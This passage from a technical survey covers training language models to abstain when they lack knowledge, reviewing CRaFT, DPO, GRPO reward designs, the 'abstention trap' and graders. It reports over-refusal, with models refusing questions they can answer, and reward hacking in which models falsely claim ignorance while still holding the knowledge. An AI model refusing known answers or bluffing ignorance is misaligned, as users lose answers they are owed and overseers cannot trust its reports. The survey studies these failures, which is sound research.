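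The second conflict is dynamic, because the labels stay fixed while the model changes during training. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a model is asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United". It answers 1, which is wrong, so the target becomes "I don't know". Partway through training it begins to answer 3, the reference answer, but the target is still "I don't know". From then on, training teaches the model to refuse a question it can answer correctly.

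Fine-tuning can make a refusal label wrong without supplying the answer, if the model had already stored it. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect with a trial run they call rehearsal training, in which they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 1,000 questions that it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on the others. On MMLU, the probability of the right answer rose for 69% of the 5,175 questions where it had been below one half. On TriviaQA, it rose for only 12% of 42,457 such questions, or 23% after rehearsal on 8,000 questions. These figures include tiny rises, and random drift alone would raise about half of the MMLU probabilities, so the share of refusal labels that became wrong must be much smaller than 69%.

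### CRaFT's remedies and what they achieved

Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, tries to remove both kinds of conflict before the real training starts:

1. Ask the model each question ten times, and record how often it is right and how similar its answers are. For multiple-choice questions, use the probabilities it gives to the four options.
2. Run the rehearsal training and repeat the measurements.
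3. Among the questions the model usually gets wrong, discard those whose success rate rose or stayed the same. This deals with dynamic conflict.
4. Keep the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent ones. This deals with static conflict, and it would remove the Rockford question if the model reliably answers "Chicago".
5. Return to the original model and fine-tune it on the remaining questions, with four refusals for every answer.

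The table compares CRaFT with the plain recipe, which changes the targets of wrongly answered questions without this filtering. Replies that were neither right nor wrong were refusals.

| Model and test | Untrained: right / wrong | Plain recipe: right / wrong | CRaFT: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6% / 52.8% | 44.5% / 39.6% | 43.9% / 36.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 54.0% / 46.0% | 41.3% / 18.3% | 38.5% / 12.9% |
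| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.8% / 33.1% | 63.9% / 21.6% | 53.3% / 9.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8% / 33.2% | 45.4% / 13.2% | 43.5% / 10.9% |

CRaFT reduced errors in every row, but it also reduced right answers. These models refused more questions, although Zhu and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce over-refusal. On MMLU, Llama 3 refused 37.1% of the questions after CRaFT and 14.5% after the plain recipe.

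Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Their own measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, simplifies to

score = right − (*R*₀/*W*₀) × wrong,

where *R*₀ and *W*₀ are the untrained model's shares of right and wrong answers. This is the two-action scoring rule with λ set to *R*₀/*W*₀, so the penalty for an error is higher when the original model was more accurate. For Llama 3 on MMLU, λ is about 2, and CRaFT scores 34.0 against 20.4 for the plain recipe. With λ = 1 the scores would be 43.7 and 42.3, and with λ below about 0.9 the plain recipe would win.

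The consistency filter in step 4 reduced over-refusal on open questions when used without step 3. On TriviaQA, it raised the share of right answers from 41.3% to 45.2% for Llama 2 and from 45.4% to 49.1% for Llama 3, though errors also rose by 2.2 and 4.8 points respectively. On MMLU, it lowered the share of right answers for both models. Conflicting labels are therefore a plausible cause of over-refusal, but the experiments do not show that removing them reliably restores the lost answers.

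### What a third class could gain and lose

A developer could give borderline questions their own training target instead of discarding them. The table below shows how often a question would get each label based on ten independent samples. With two classes, the developer trains the model to answer if at least five samples are right. With three classes, a question is known if at least eight samples are right, unknown if at most one is right, and uncertain otherwise.

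| True success rate | Label with two classes | Label with three classes |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | "I don't know" 99% | Unknown 54%, uncertain 46% |
| 50% | Answer 62%, "I don't know" 38% | Uncertain 93% |
| 70% | Answer 95% | Uncertain 62%, known 38% |

A third class helps most with the 50% question. With two classes, similar questions would often get opposite targets, which is the static conflict. A third class would also reduce the dynamic conflict. If the model's success rate on the Boardwalk question rises from 20% to 60% during training, "I don't know" becomes a bad target, but "I'm not sure which band that was" remains true throughout. The video model that refused too much without a "guess" option is some evidence that a third class helps.

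The harm from a mistake at the upper border depends on what the third reply is. In the earlier example with λ = 3, a direct answer is worth 0.80 on average if the model is right 95% of the time, and a refusal is worth 0. With the same invented values as before, a hedged answer is worth 0.615 and a related-knowledge reply only 0.14. If the model treats a known question as uncertain, a hedged answer loses little, but a related-knowledge reply is nearly as bad as a refusal. The border between known questions and related-knowledge replies therefore needs the most reliable labels.

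The table's other two rows show the drawback of adding a third class. Questions with success rates of 15% and 70% have stable labels when there is one border in the middle, but unstable labels when there are two borders nearer the ends. The lower border is a particular risk because unknown questions can greatly outnumber uncertain ones. If 90 questions in 100 are unknown and 4 are uncertain, mislabelling just 5% of the unknown questions as uncertain means that they make up more than half of the uncertain class. The model could then learn to offer "related facts" when it has none.

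Leaving gaps between the classes would remove many of these unstable labels, and re-sorting the questions between rounds of training would help keep the labels accurate as the model changes. Neither step solves the Rockford problem, because a third kind of reply gives the model no new way to detect a mistake it makes every time.

### Irrelevant documents and later training

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, which can cause over-refusal even in a model with no special refusal training. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B with ten documents chosen to resemble the question in wording and meaning without containing the answer. The model refused 35.5% of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory, compared with none when it was given no documents.

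One study compared R-Tuning with in-context fine-tuning, which also puts documents in the training prompts. The version that refused most accurately was trained with only irrelevant documents. Its target was the correct answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't, so the model could learn not to refuse just because a document was useless. The first three columns of figures show over-refusal, and the last shows correct answers plus proper refusals when all the documents were irrelevant.

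| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant | Overall accuracy, ten irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.5% | 0% | 29.0% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% | 45.7% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents only | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| In-context, both kinds, always answering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43.0% |

R-Tuning nearly doubled over-refusal when the documents were irrelevant, while in-context fine-tuning reduced it. However, the model fine-tuned in-context over-refused 17.1% of the time when one document contained the answer, apparently because it had become too likely to ignore the documents. The version in the last row had no over-refusals because it never refused.

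Some of these over-refusals may have been reasonable, because Zhou and colleagues expected an answer to every question at the SliCK levels HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown, and many MaybeKnown questions are uncertain ones. They also tried checking the model's uncertainty without the documents before deciding whether to use them. With ten irrelevant documents, this cut the in-context model's over-refusal rate from 27.0% to 17.6% and raised its overall accuracy to 72.9%.

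Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, found a similar side effect when they trained models to judge whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question. The models became less willing to answer even when it did. Training on ordinary question-answering examples was a poor remedy, because every passage in them contained the answer. The instruction to reply "Not Provided" when information was missing therefore never changed the target answer, and the models learned to ignore it. Li and colleagues instead added instructions that changed every answer, for example by specifying its tense or length, so that the models had to attend to the whole prompt. They report an improvement of up to 34.7% on questions the passage could not answer.

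Safety training can also shift the boundary between answering and refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced correct answers, whereas the reverse order preserved them and still taught both kinds of refusal. Most chatbots have already had safety training, so developers who add knowledge refusals to a finished chatbot are using the order that reduced correct answers.

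## Training with preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model one good reply to each question, without a worse reply to compare it with. The model never learns that "I don't know" is a poor reply to the question about gold, or that naming the wrong band is worse than admitting doubt. Preference training and reinforcement learning supply those comparisons. Both can reduce over-refusal, but reinforcement learning with a badly chosen reward can also produce a model that refuses everything.

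### Different preferences for different questions

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, built preference pairs for chatbots that search for documents before answering. They sorted questions into four groups by whether the model could answer from memory and whether the documents contained or implied the answer. They tested the model's memory by sampling answers without any documents, and asked GPT-4o to judge the documents.

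| Who has the answer | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Model and documents | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| Model only | The right answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer given after reading the documents |
| Documents only | The right answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with and without the documents |
| Neither | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with and without the documents; the right answer |

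In the last entry, Sun and colleagues reject even the right answer because they don't want to encourage lucky guesses. For the Boardwalk question with no useful documents, the preferred response therefore depends on the cut-off for counting an answer as known. If 60% is enough, the model learns to prefer "Oasis" to "I don't know". Otherwise, it learns the reverse.

They trained on these pairs with DPO, which minimises

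−log σ(τ × [log *P*(preferred reply) − log *P*(rejected reply)]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and τ sets how much the gap counts. (The standard version measures both probabilities relative to the model before training.) Since only the gap matters, a model can reduce this loss by making both replies less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Sun and colleagues noticed this tendency and added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred reply. They also trained the model to predict which group a question belongs to, which helped only slightly.

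The training started from Llama models that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle irrelevant documents, and used 10,000 preference examples. The test had 3,000 questions.

| Before → after | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, when the model or documents had one | 70.2% → 63.7% | 71.0% → 67.9% | 60.9% → 64.5% |
| Abstentions, when neither did | 0% → 65.0% | 0% → 56.7% | 10.2% → 67.9% |
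| Share of abstentions that were justified | none → 61.7% | none → 63.5% | 71.8% → 61.8% |

The models learned to abstain and gave only modestly fewer right answers, but more than a third of their abstentions were on questions whose answers they knew or had in their documents. Both the preference loss and the fine-tuning loss were necessary. Without the preference loss, the 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 78.6% of the questions in the last group but got only 38.8% of the answerable ones right. Without the fine-tuning loss, it abstained on just 3.5% of the last group. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with the Idk data set, where imitation taught the model to refuse and training on preferences recovered some of the lost answers.

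A developer could also write preference pairs for uncertain questions, though Sun and colleagues didn't. For the Boardwalk, the preferred reply might be a few facts about the club. The rejected replies would be a flat "Oasis", a flat wrong name, "I don't know", and a copy of the preferred reply with one fact made false. The altered copy matters because a reply could win the other comparisons just by sounding informative. For Kalai's birthday, a plain admission of not knowing should beat one padded with Kalai's job title.

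### Telling the model its knowledge state

Another approach is to put the class of the question into the prompt. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks the model each training question six times and describes the result in words.

| Six answers | Knowledge state | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| All right | Has knowledge, honest | Gold's symbol |
| Some right, but they disagree | Has knowledge, not honest | The Boardwalk |
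| All wrong, and they agree | No knowledge, honest | "Sydney" as the capital of Australia |
| All wrong, and they disagree | No knowledge, not honest | Kalai's birthday |

The label "honest" is misleading because it means only that the answers agree. A model counts as honest if it says "Sydney" six times, but not if it guesses a different birthday each time. Still, the second row is close to the uncertain class, and few other methods keep it separate.

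Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on questions paired with these knowledge states. They then trained it using PPO, with a reward of one point for a correct answer plus a bonus or penalty of up to two points for the state. As they write the formula, the bonus or penalty depends only on the question's state, so it can't by itself make one reply to that question score higher than another. When the chatbot is in use, a separately trained model predicts the state, and another model checks the answer against Wikipedia passages.

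Most of the gain over a similar method came from describing the model's state in words. With fine-tuning alone, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 72.3% of the questions it knew when the prompt included these descriptions, and 70.2% when the prompt gave numerical scores instead. PPO raised the 72.3% to 73.8%, and the Wikipedia check raised it to 74.3%. Dong and colleagues say descriptions work better than scores because words carry richer meaning, but their method also reduces two scores to four categories, which may be what helps. When Yang and colleagues trained a model to state its own confidence, words and percentages worked about equally well.

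### How GRPO scores a reply

Much of the recent work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that grades each reply against other replies to the same question:

1. Sample a group of replies from the model, for example eight.
2. Give each reply a reward *r*.
3. Calculate each reply's advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
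4. Adjust the model so that replies with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose two of the eight replies are right, two abstain and four are wrong. With a ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1, the mean is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83. A right answer gets an advantage of 1.25/0.83 ≈ 1.51, an abstention 0.25/0.83 ≈ 0.30, and a wrong answer −0.75/0.83 ≈ −0.90. The table compares this with a binary reward, which gives −1 for anything except a right answer, and with two other groups.

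| Reward | Right / abstaining / wrong | Advantage if right | If abstaining | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 2 / 2 / 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Ternary | 2 / 2 / 4 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Ternary | 4 / 2 / 2 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| Ternary | 0 / 2 / 6 | – | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The binary reward treats an abstention like a wrong answer, so training soon eliminates abstentions. The ternary reward favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group and discourages it when they don't. No one has to label the questions in advance, and the boundary between answering and abstaining moves as the model changes, which avoids the problem of outdated labels in supervised fine-tuning.

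However, a ternary reward still trains only two actions. The chatbot gets the Boardwalk question right more often than wrong, so this reward pushes it to answer "Oasis" every time without expressing uncertainty, as it does for a question the chatbot always gets right.

### What the ternary reward achieved

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained two chat models with this reward on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the averages when the models answered from memory. In nearly all the remaining replies, the models abstained.

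| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1% / 53.1% | 22.7% / 61.4% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% / 33.5% | 9.8% / 11.3% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% / 63.3% | 28.6% / 70.6% |
| Ternary reward (TruthRL) | 31.0% / 20.5% | 18.6% / 12.9% |

TruthRL removed more than half the errors and lost between one and four right answers per hundred questions. R-Tuning, the supervised method, lost about twelve. With retrieved documents, TruthRL also raised Llama's right answers on CRAG from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut its wrong ones from 43.5% to 19.4%. The models' behaviour carried over to school maths, where the R-Tuning model refused 91.3% of the problems. The TruthRL model refused 2.7% and gave slightly more right answers than before training.

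Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. In theory, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 25% with a reward of −0.5, and above 75% with a reward of +0.5. On CRAG with documents, abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% as the reward went from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5, and errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. They recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the best "truthfulness" score. That score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it also counts abstentions as zero, and a developer with a different λ would choose a different reward.

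Extra labels made the results worse. In one version, the model earned +1 for abstaining on any question it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, and its truthfulness score fell from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues suspect that the labels became outdated during training.

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the same kind of reward but changes the penalty for errors. They trained with different values of λ to produce the series of cautious and bold models that they combined on logic puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) point out in *Honesty Is a Race* that, in those experiments, the model abstained too much for a while under one penalty and then recovered, but ended up abstaining on everything under a harsher one.

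### The abstention trap

The last row of the table of advantages shows how that can happen. When a group contains no right answer, each abstention gets a large advantage of 1.73. Such groups are common early in training, and the model learns from them to abstain even on questions it could have answered.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the ternary reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common of those that taught the model anything about abstaining. With the smallest batch size they tried, the model soon abstained on every question. All replies in a group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

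KARL gives right answers a reward of +1 and wrong answers −1. Abstentions get +1 if no reply in the group is right, and −1 otherwise. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use this rule. The other half use a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, so that groups with no right answer have no effect. In the second stage, all the questions use the KARL rule.

| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B: right / abstaining / wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right / abstaining / wrong |
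|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% / 6.0% / 55.3% | 23.0% / 32.5% / 44.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% / 0% / 43.7% | 37.0% / 0% / 63.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% / 53.6% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 83.0% / 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 40.6% / 16.7% | 26.3% / 49.5% / 24.2% |

KARL gives more right answers than the ternary reward but also more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues prefer it because it has a higher "reliability" score, which penalises both errors and excessive abstention. Under the scoring rule with an explicit penalty λ, KARL is better only when λ is below 1.5 for Llama and below about 0.75 for Qwen. It is therefore better suited to quizzes than to medical use, where wrong answers do more harm.

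The model must still abstain sometimes after the first stage. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in that stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because GRPO can only reinforce replies that the model produces. For the same reason, developers would need to teach the format of related-knowledge replies by imitation before rewarding them.

KARL is also a poor fit for uncertain questions. If the model answers every time and is right 15% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 73% chance of containing a right one, in which case KARL penalizes abstaining as much as being wrong. For the Boardwalk, that chance is over 99.9%. *BAPO* (2026), a method for search agents, also bases its reward for abstaining on the group. It withholds this reward early in training so that the model can't exploit "I don't know" as a shortcut, a form of reward hacking that leads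 to the same trap.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the usual safeguard, a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model, doesn't prevent the collapse. If *P* is the probability that the model answers at all, the gradients from the rewards and the penalty both contain the factor *P*(1 − *P*), which shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the penalty's pull towards the original model is about 87% weaker at *P* = 1% than at *P* = 50%.

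The proof requires that answering everything loses points on average and that decisions on different questions depend partly on the same parts of the model. A model that made each decision separately would not collapse into refusing everything. In the tests, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. Developers could easily miss the collapse, because the average reward rises towards zero, the score for refusing everything, as the model refuses more questions.

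GRPO can also cancel the effect of the developer's chosen penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that seven of eight replies abstain and one is wrong. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether λ is 3 or 100. If the one answer is right instead, its advantage is +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model learns as if λ were 1, and the threshold for answering moves to 50%.

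### When "I don't know" becomes a bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov studied when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, meaning to claim ignorance of something it knows. In their code experiments, a model has to say whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" earns a reward *b* without any check. Answering "buggy" earns *r*, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. If the model can find such an input with probability *p*, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns *pr* on average, so bluffing earns a higher reward when *b* is greater than *pr*.

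Abstention has the same structure, because a grader can check an answer but can't easily check whether the model really lacks one. Adding λ to each of the usual rewards (1, 0 and −λ) gives 1 + λ for a right answer, λ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The familiar confidence threshold then becomes a limit on the penalty:

λ < *p*/(1 − *p*).

Here *p* is the model's average success rate over the training questions. A small Qwen model answered 70.1% of school maths problems correctly, so the limit was 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.3. Bottman and Oblomkov report that the model kept answering in a run that corresponds to λ ≈ 3 but collapsed into false claims of ignorance in two runs at λ ≈ 9. Across all their experiments, including those on code and logic problems, no run on the safe side of the limit collapsed.

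The run at λ ≈ 3 survived even though it was on the side of the limit where collapse was expected, and the paper's title refers to their explanation. Training makes the safe reply more common, but it also makes the model better at the task. If *p* rises far enough before honest attempts disappear, the model recovers. To test this, they replaced the checker in their logic experiments with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so improving no longer increased the model's reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with a checker survived and two were undecided.

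In one set of logic experiments, the collapsed models gave the same verdict on nearly all problems after training, but they retained the information needed to tell the two kinds of problem apart. A probe fitted before training could still separate them afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99. Developers therefore can't take a rise in "I don't know" answers as evidence that a model has lost information.

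Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with generous rewards for honest attempts and tightening them once the model has improved. In one logic task, three runs that followed this schedule stayed at least 67% honest, while three runs without it fell to 4–15% at the same reward before partly recovering. For abstention, this would mean starting with a small λ and raising it later. Overly generous rewards can also cause errors. When Bottman and Oblomkov set a very high reward for finding bugs, two code models began calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

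The limit may also help explain why Gao and colleagues ran into the trap. Before training, 41% of Llama's answers and 34% of Qwen's answers to Natural Questions were right, which puts the limits at about 0.7 and 0.5. The ternary reward has λ = 1, above both. A developer could lower the risk by adding questions the model knows, which raises *p*. The comparison is rough because Bottman and Oblomkov's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and they found that dividing moves the threshold. Their abstention result also rests on one small model and a few runs.

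### Adding a reward for related knowledge

If a related-knowledge reply now gets a reward of 0.3, a group with two such replies, two abstentions and four wrong answers has a mean reward of (0.6 − 4)/8 = −0.425. The advantages are about 1.24 for related knowledge, 0.73 for abstaining and −0.98 for a wrong answer. Both kinds of honest reply therefore become more common, and related-knowledge replies increase more than abstentions.

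As the wrong answers disappear, training increasingly compares related-knowledge replies with plain abstentions. In a group with four of each, the related-knowledge replies get an advantage of +1 and the abstentions get −1. Dividing by the standard deviation again makes these advantages the same whether the extra reward is 0.3 or 0.01. Any bonus for sounding informative, however small, can therefore eliminate plain abstention, even on questions like Kalai's birthday. Without the division, the advantages would be proportional to the bonus, at ±0.15 for a bonus of 0.3 and ±0.005 for a bonus of 0.01.

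Checking the facts changes the result. If one of the two related-knowledge replies in the first group earns −1 for a false statement, the true reply gets an advantage of about 1.65 and the false one −0.76. These average 0.44, well below the 1.09 for abstaining. With these rewards, the model gains from offering related facts only if more than 77% of such replies are entirely true.

The grader also has to catch useless facts and hints at an answer, just as the developer did when writing the training answers. With 10,000 questions, eight replies to each and three facts per reply, there are 240,000 facts to check in a single pass. If each check cost as much as in Becker and colleagues' experiment, the total would be around $260, which is affordable. But the grader also has to be accurate, because over thousands of replies the model will learn to make whatever kinds of false statement the grader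 tends to miss.

*Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) is the closest published work to this. It rewards the model both for refusing and for giving a correct clarification afterward. A clarification explains what is wrong with the question or missing from it, so it suits unanswerable questions better than answerable ones the model doesn't know. The paper is still a precedent for grading what the model says after "I don't know".

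Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, studied a more general form of a reply with an intermediate reward. Success earns 1, an error earns 0 and a safe fallback earns *c*, a value between 0 and 1. In a maze task, the fallback was to walk to a safe square instead of the goal. Ordinary training worked only within a narrow range of *c*. At 0.1 the model almost never used the fallback, at 0.2 it made some progress and then stalled, and at 0.3 and above it soon used only the fallback.

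Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − *c*) log *P*(success) + *c* log *P*(no error).

The logarithms keep the incentive to succeed strong even when the model has almost stopped attempting answers, because log *P*(success) falls steeply as success becomes rare. A single model learned five levels of caution, which users select with a sentence in the prompt. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, the most cautious level reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

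A developer could add a third term for related-knowledge replies, covering the probability that the reply is either a right answer or a set of true, useful facts, but nobody has tried this. The maze results suggest that an intermediate reward of 0.3 in ordinary GRPO might need careful tuning, although the safe square in the maze was always easy to reach, whereas true and relevant facts are not always available.

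### Deciding outside the model

All these methods try to train the model to decide when to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may be unnecessary. Its method, TAPS, first uses a binary reward to train the model only to answer correctly. A separate confidence estimator then scores each answer, and the software withholds any answer that scores below a threshold.

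To compare methods fairly, researchers measure the error rate among the answers given while holding the share of questions answered constant. Otherwise, a very cautious model looks better than it is. For example, a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right has a lower error rate than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. But the second model might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of.

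The table gives error rates averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. In each row, the other two systems answered the same share of questions as the abstention-trained model. UCPO is another reinforcement learning method, and the estimator is a probe of the model's hidden states.

| Abstention training | Its error rate | Original model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
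| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL beat the original model with a probe, but mostly because it had become better at answering. The original model got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on wrong, about the same as the 84.6% for semantic entropy applied to the original model. TAPS's small lead over TruthRL came entirely from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, and on the other two models TAPS made slightly more errors on average. TAPS has a clearer advantage in control, because a developer can change its threshold at any time. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. Changing this reward had a larger effect in Wei and colleagues' own test, which used retrieved documents.

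Che and colleagues recommend a similar separation, in which the model always answers and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The reward for the report is 1 − (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and 1 − *c*² if it is wrong, and this is added to a reward for being right. A chatbot with a 60% chance of being right about Oasis does best by reporting 0.6, which earns 0.76 on average, compared with 0.60 for claiming certainty. Because the model can never abstain during training, it avoids the trap.

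Some evidence counts against using an external threshold. In a comparison by Arora and colleagues, GracefulRL solved more maths problems with fewer errors than a model trained in much the same way to report its confidence. A model may be able to judge a long calculation better while it is still working on it. By contrast, *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and states the rewards for answering and abstaining in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues found that leading models largely ignored stated penalties, so prompting alone may not be enough.

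An external score could also separate three classes if the developer set two thresholds instead of one. The software would show the user answers with high scores, prompt the model for related facts when the score was in the middle, and reply that the model doesn't know when the score was low. A quiz app and a hospital could then use the same model with different thresholds. A middle score would require a second reply from the model, and the related facts in that reply would still need to be checked separately.

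## Testing whether the model treats each kind of question as intended

A developer should test the trained model on questions it did not see in training, sorted by how well it knew the answers before training, and count its replies separately for each class. The table gives invented counts for two models, with 100 questions in each class. A hedged answer counts as correct if its guess is correct and as wrong otherwise.

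| Model and class | Correct | Wrong | Related knowledge | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, known | 92 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A, uncertain | 18 | 12 | 64 | 6 |
| A, unknown | 0 | 14 | 6 | 80 |
| A, total | 110 | 28 | 74 | 88 |
| B, known | 74 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| B, uncertain | 36 | 24 | 10 | 30 |
| B, unknown | 0 | 2 | 60 | 38 |
| B, total | 110 | 28 | 74 | 88 |

Both models answer 37% of the questions correctly and refuse 29%, so neither figure distinguishes them. The difference appears only when each class of question is scored separately. Model B refuses a fifth of the questions it knows, and it offers "related facts" on most of the questions where it probably has none.

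| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy kept on known questions | Correct replies to known questions ÷ all known questions | 92% | 74% |
| Over-refusal | Abstentions on known questions ÷ all known questions | 2% | 20% |
| Related knowledge on uncertain questions | Related-knowledge replies to uncertain questions ÷ all uncertain questions | 64% | 10% |
| Abstention on unknown questions | Abstentions on unknown questions ÷ all unknown questions | 80% | 38% |
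| Errors among attempted answers | Wrong ÷ (correct + wrong), all classes | 20% | 20% |

The second and fourth measures closely resemble Yang and colleagues' over-conservativeness and prudence scores. A model that gives a related-knowledge reply to a known question also withholds an answer it has. Counting these replies as over-refusals raises the over-refusal rate to 6% for A and 24% for B.

Giving each reply a value doesn't separate the models unless somebody checks the facts in the replies. With the earlier values (1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and an average of 0.14 for related knowledge), both models score 36.4. But if half of the related-knowledge replies to unknown questions contain a false fact, those replies are worth an average of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.4, and A scores 33.1 and B scores 4.0.

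A hundred questions per class is a fairly small sample. A measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.5 with 1,000. The uncertain rows also contain the label noise that Aijaz and colleagues found, so some apparent mistakes in that class will be labelling errors.

### How graders treat the middle class

Filling in the first table requires a grader that can recognise four kinds of reply, but published graders are built for answers and refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 short factual questions, uses a language model to grade each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right figure is 24.8, "25" is partially correct. "Not attempted" is only for replies that give no answer, such as those in which the model says it doesn't know.

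*AbstentionBench* defines abstention more broadly, as any reply that refrains from directly answering, including one that communicates uncertainty or answers only part of the question. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a test about the video game Minecraft, uses three labels: abstention, answer, and denial that the thing asked about exists. The table applies the three sets of definitions to possible replies to the Boardwalk question.

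| Reply | Jackson and colleagues | *AbstentionBench* | Thakur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it was Oasis, but I'm not sure." | Correct | Unclear | Answer |
| "I'm not sure which band that was", then facts about the club | Not attempted | Abstention | Abstention |
| Facts about the club, with no admission of doubt | Unclear | Probably abstention | Answer |
| "I don't know." | Not attempted | Abstention | Abstention |

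The second and fourth rows are identical. On all three tests, a related-knowledge reply gets the same score as "I don't know", even if it contains false facts. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has harsher rules. The model must reply in four fixed lines, one of which states whether it is answering or abstaining. The strict grader treats any reply without that line as an attempted answer, so a related-knowledge reply in ordinary prose would count as a wrong answer.

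Thakur and colleagues' instructions come closest to what a grader of related knowledge needs. They include worked examples about invented creatures. In one, the model responds that it doesn't have the health of a "glow lichen golem" and adds the health of two other golems. This counts as an abstention. In another, the model responds that it doesn't have one skeleton's attack speed, gives a similar skeleton's figure and adds that the two are probably the same. This counts as an answer because the model uses the second skeleton's speed to guess the first's.

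Their third label, for replies that deny the thing asked about exists, keeps these denials separate from abstentions. For example, the game added copper horse armour in 2025, after the cut-off for the documents the models could search. When asked how many armour points it gives, Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give none, but the correct answer is four. Without documents, such denials made up 32.4% of all replies to questions the models couldn't answer. Counting them as abstentions would raise the average abstention rate from 17.1% to 49.5%.

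A grader for related-knowledge replies could make four checks, in this order:

1. **Is there a guess?** If the reply states an answer or clearly hints at one, grade that answer as right or wrong, whatever else the reply contains.
2. **Is the gap stated?** The reply has to admit which fact is missing. Otherwise the reader may take the background for an answer.
3. **Is every fact true?** A false fact makes the reply an error, and so does an unsupported claim that something doesn't exist.
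4. **Is it relevant?** If no fact helps to find the answer or narrow it down, count the reply as a padded abstention.

The last check is only a judgement about likely usefulness, and ratings by users are needed to confirm it.

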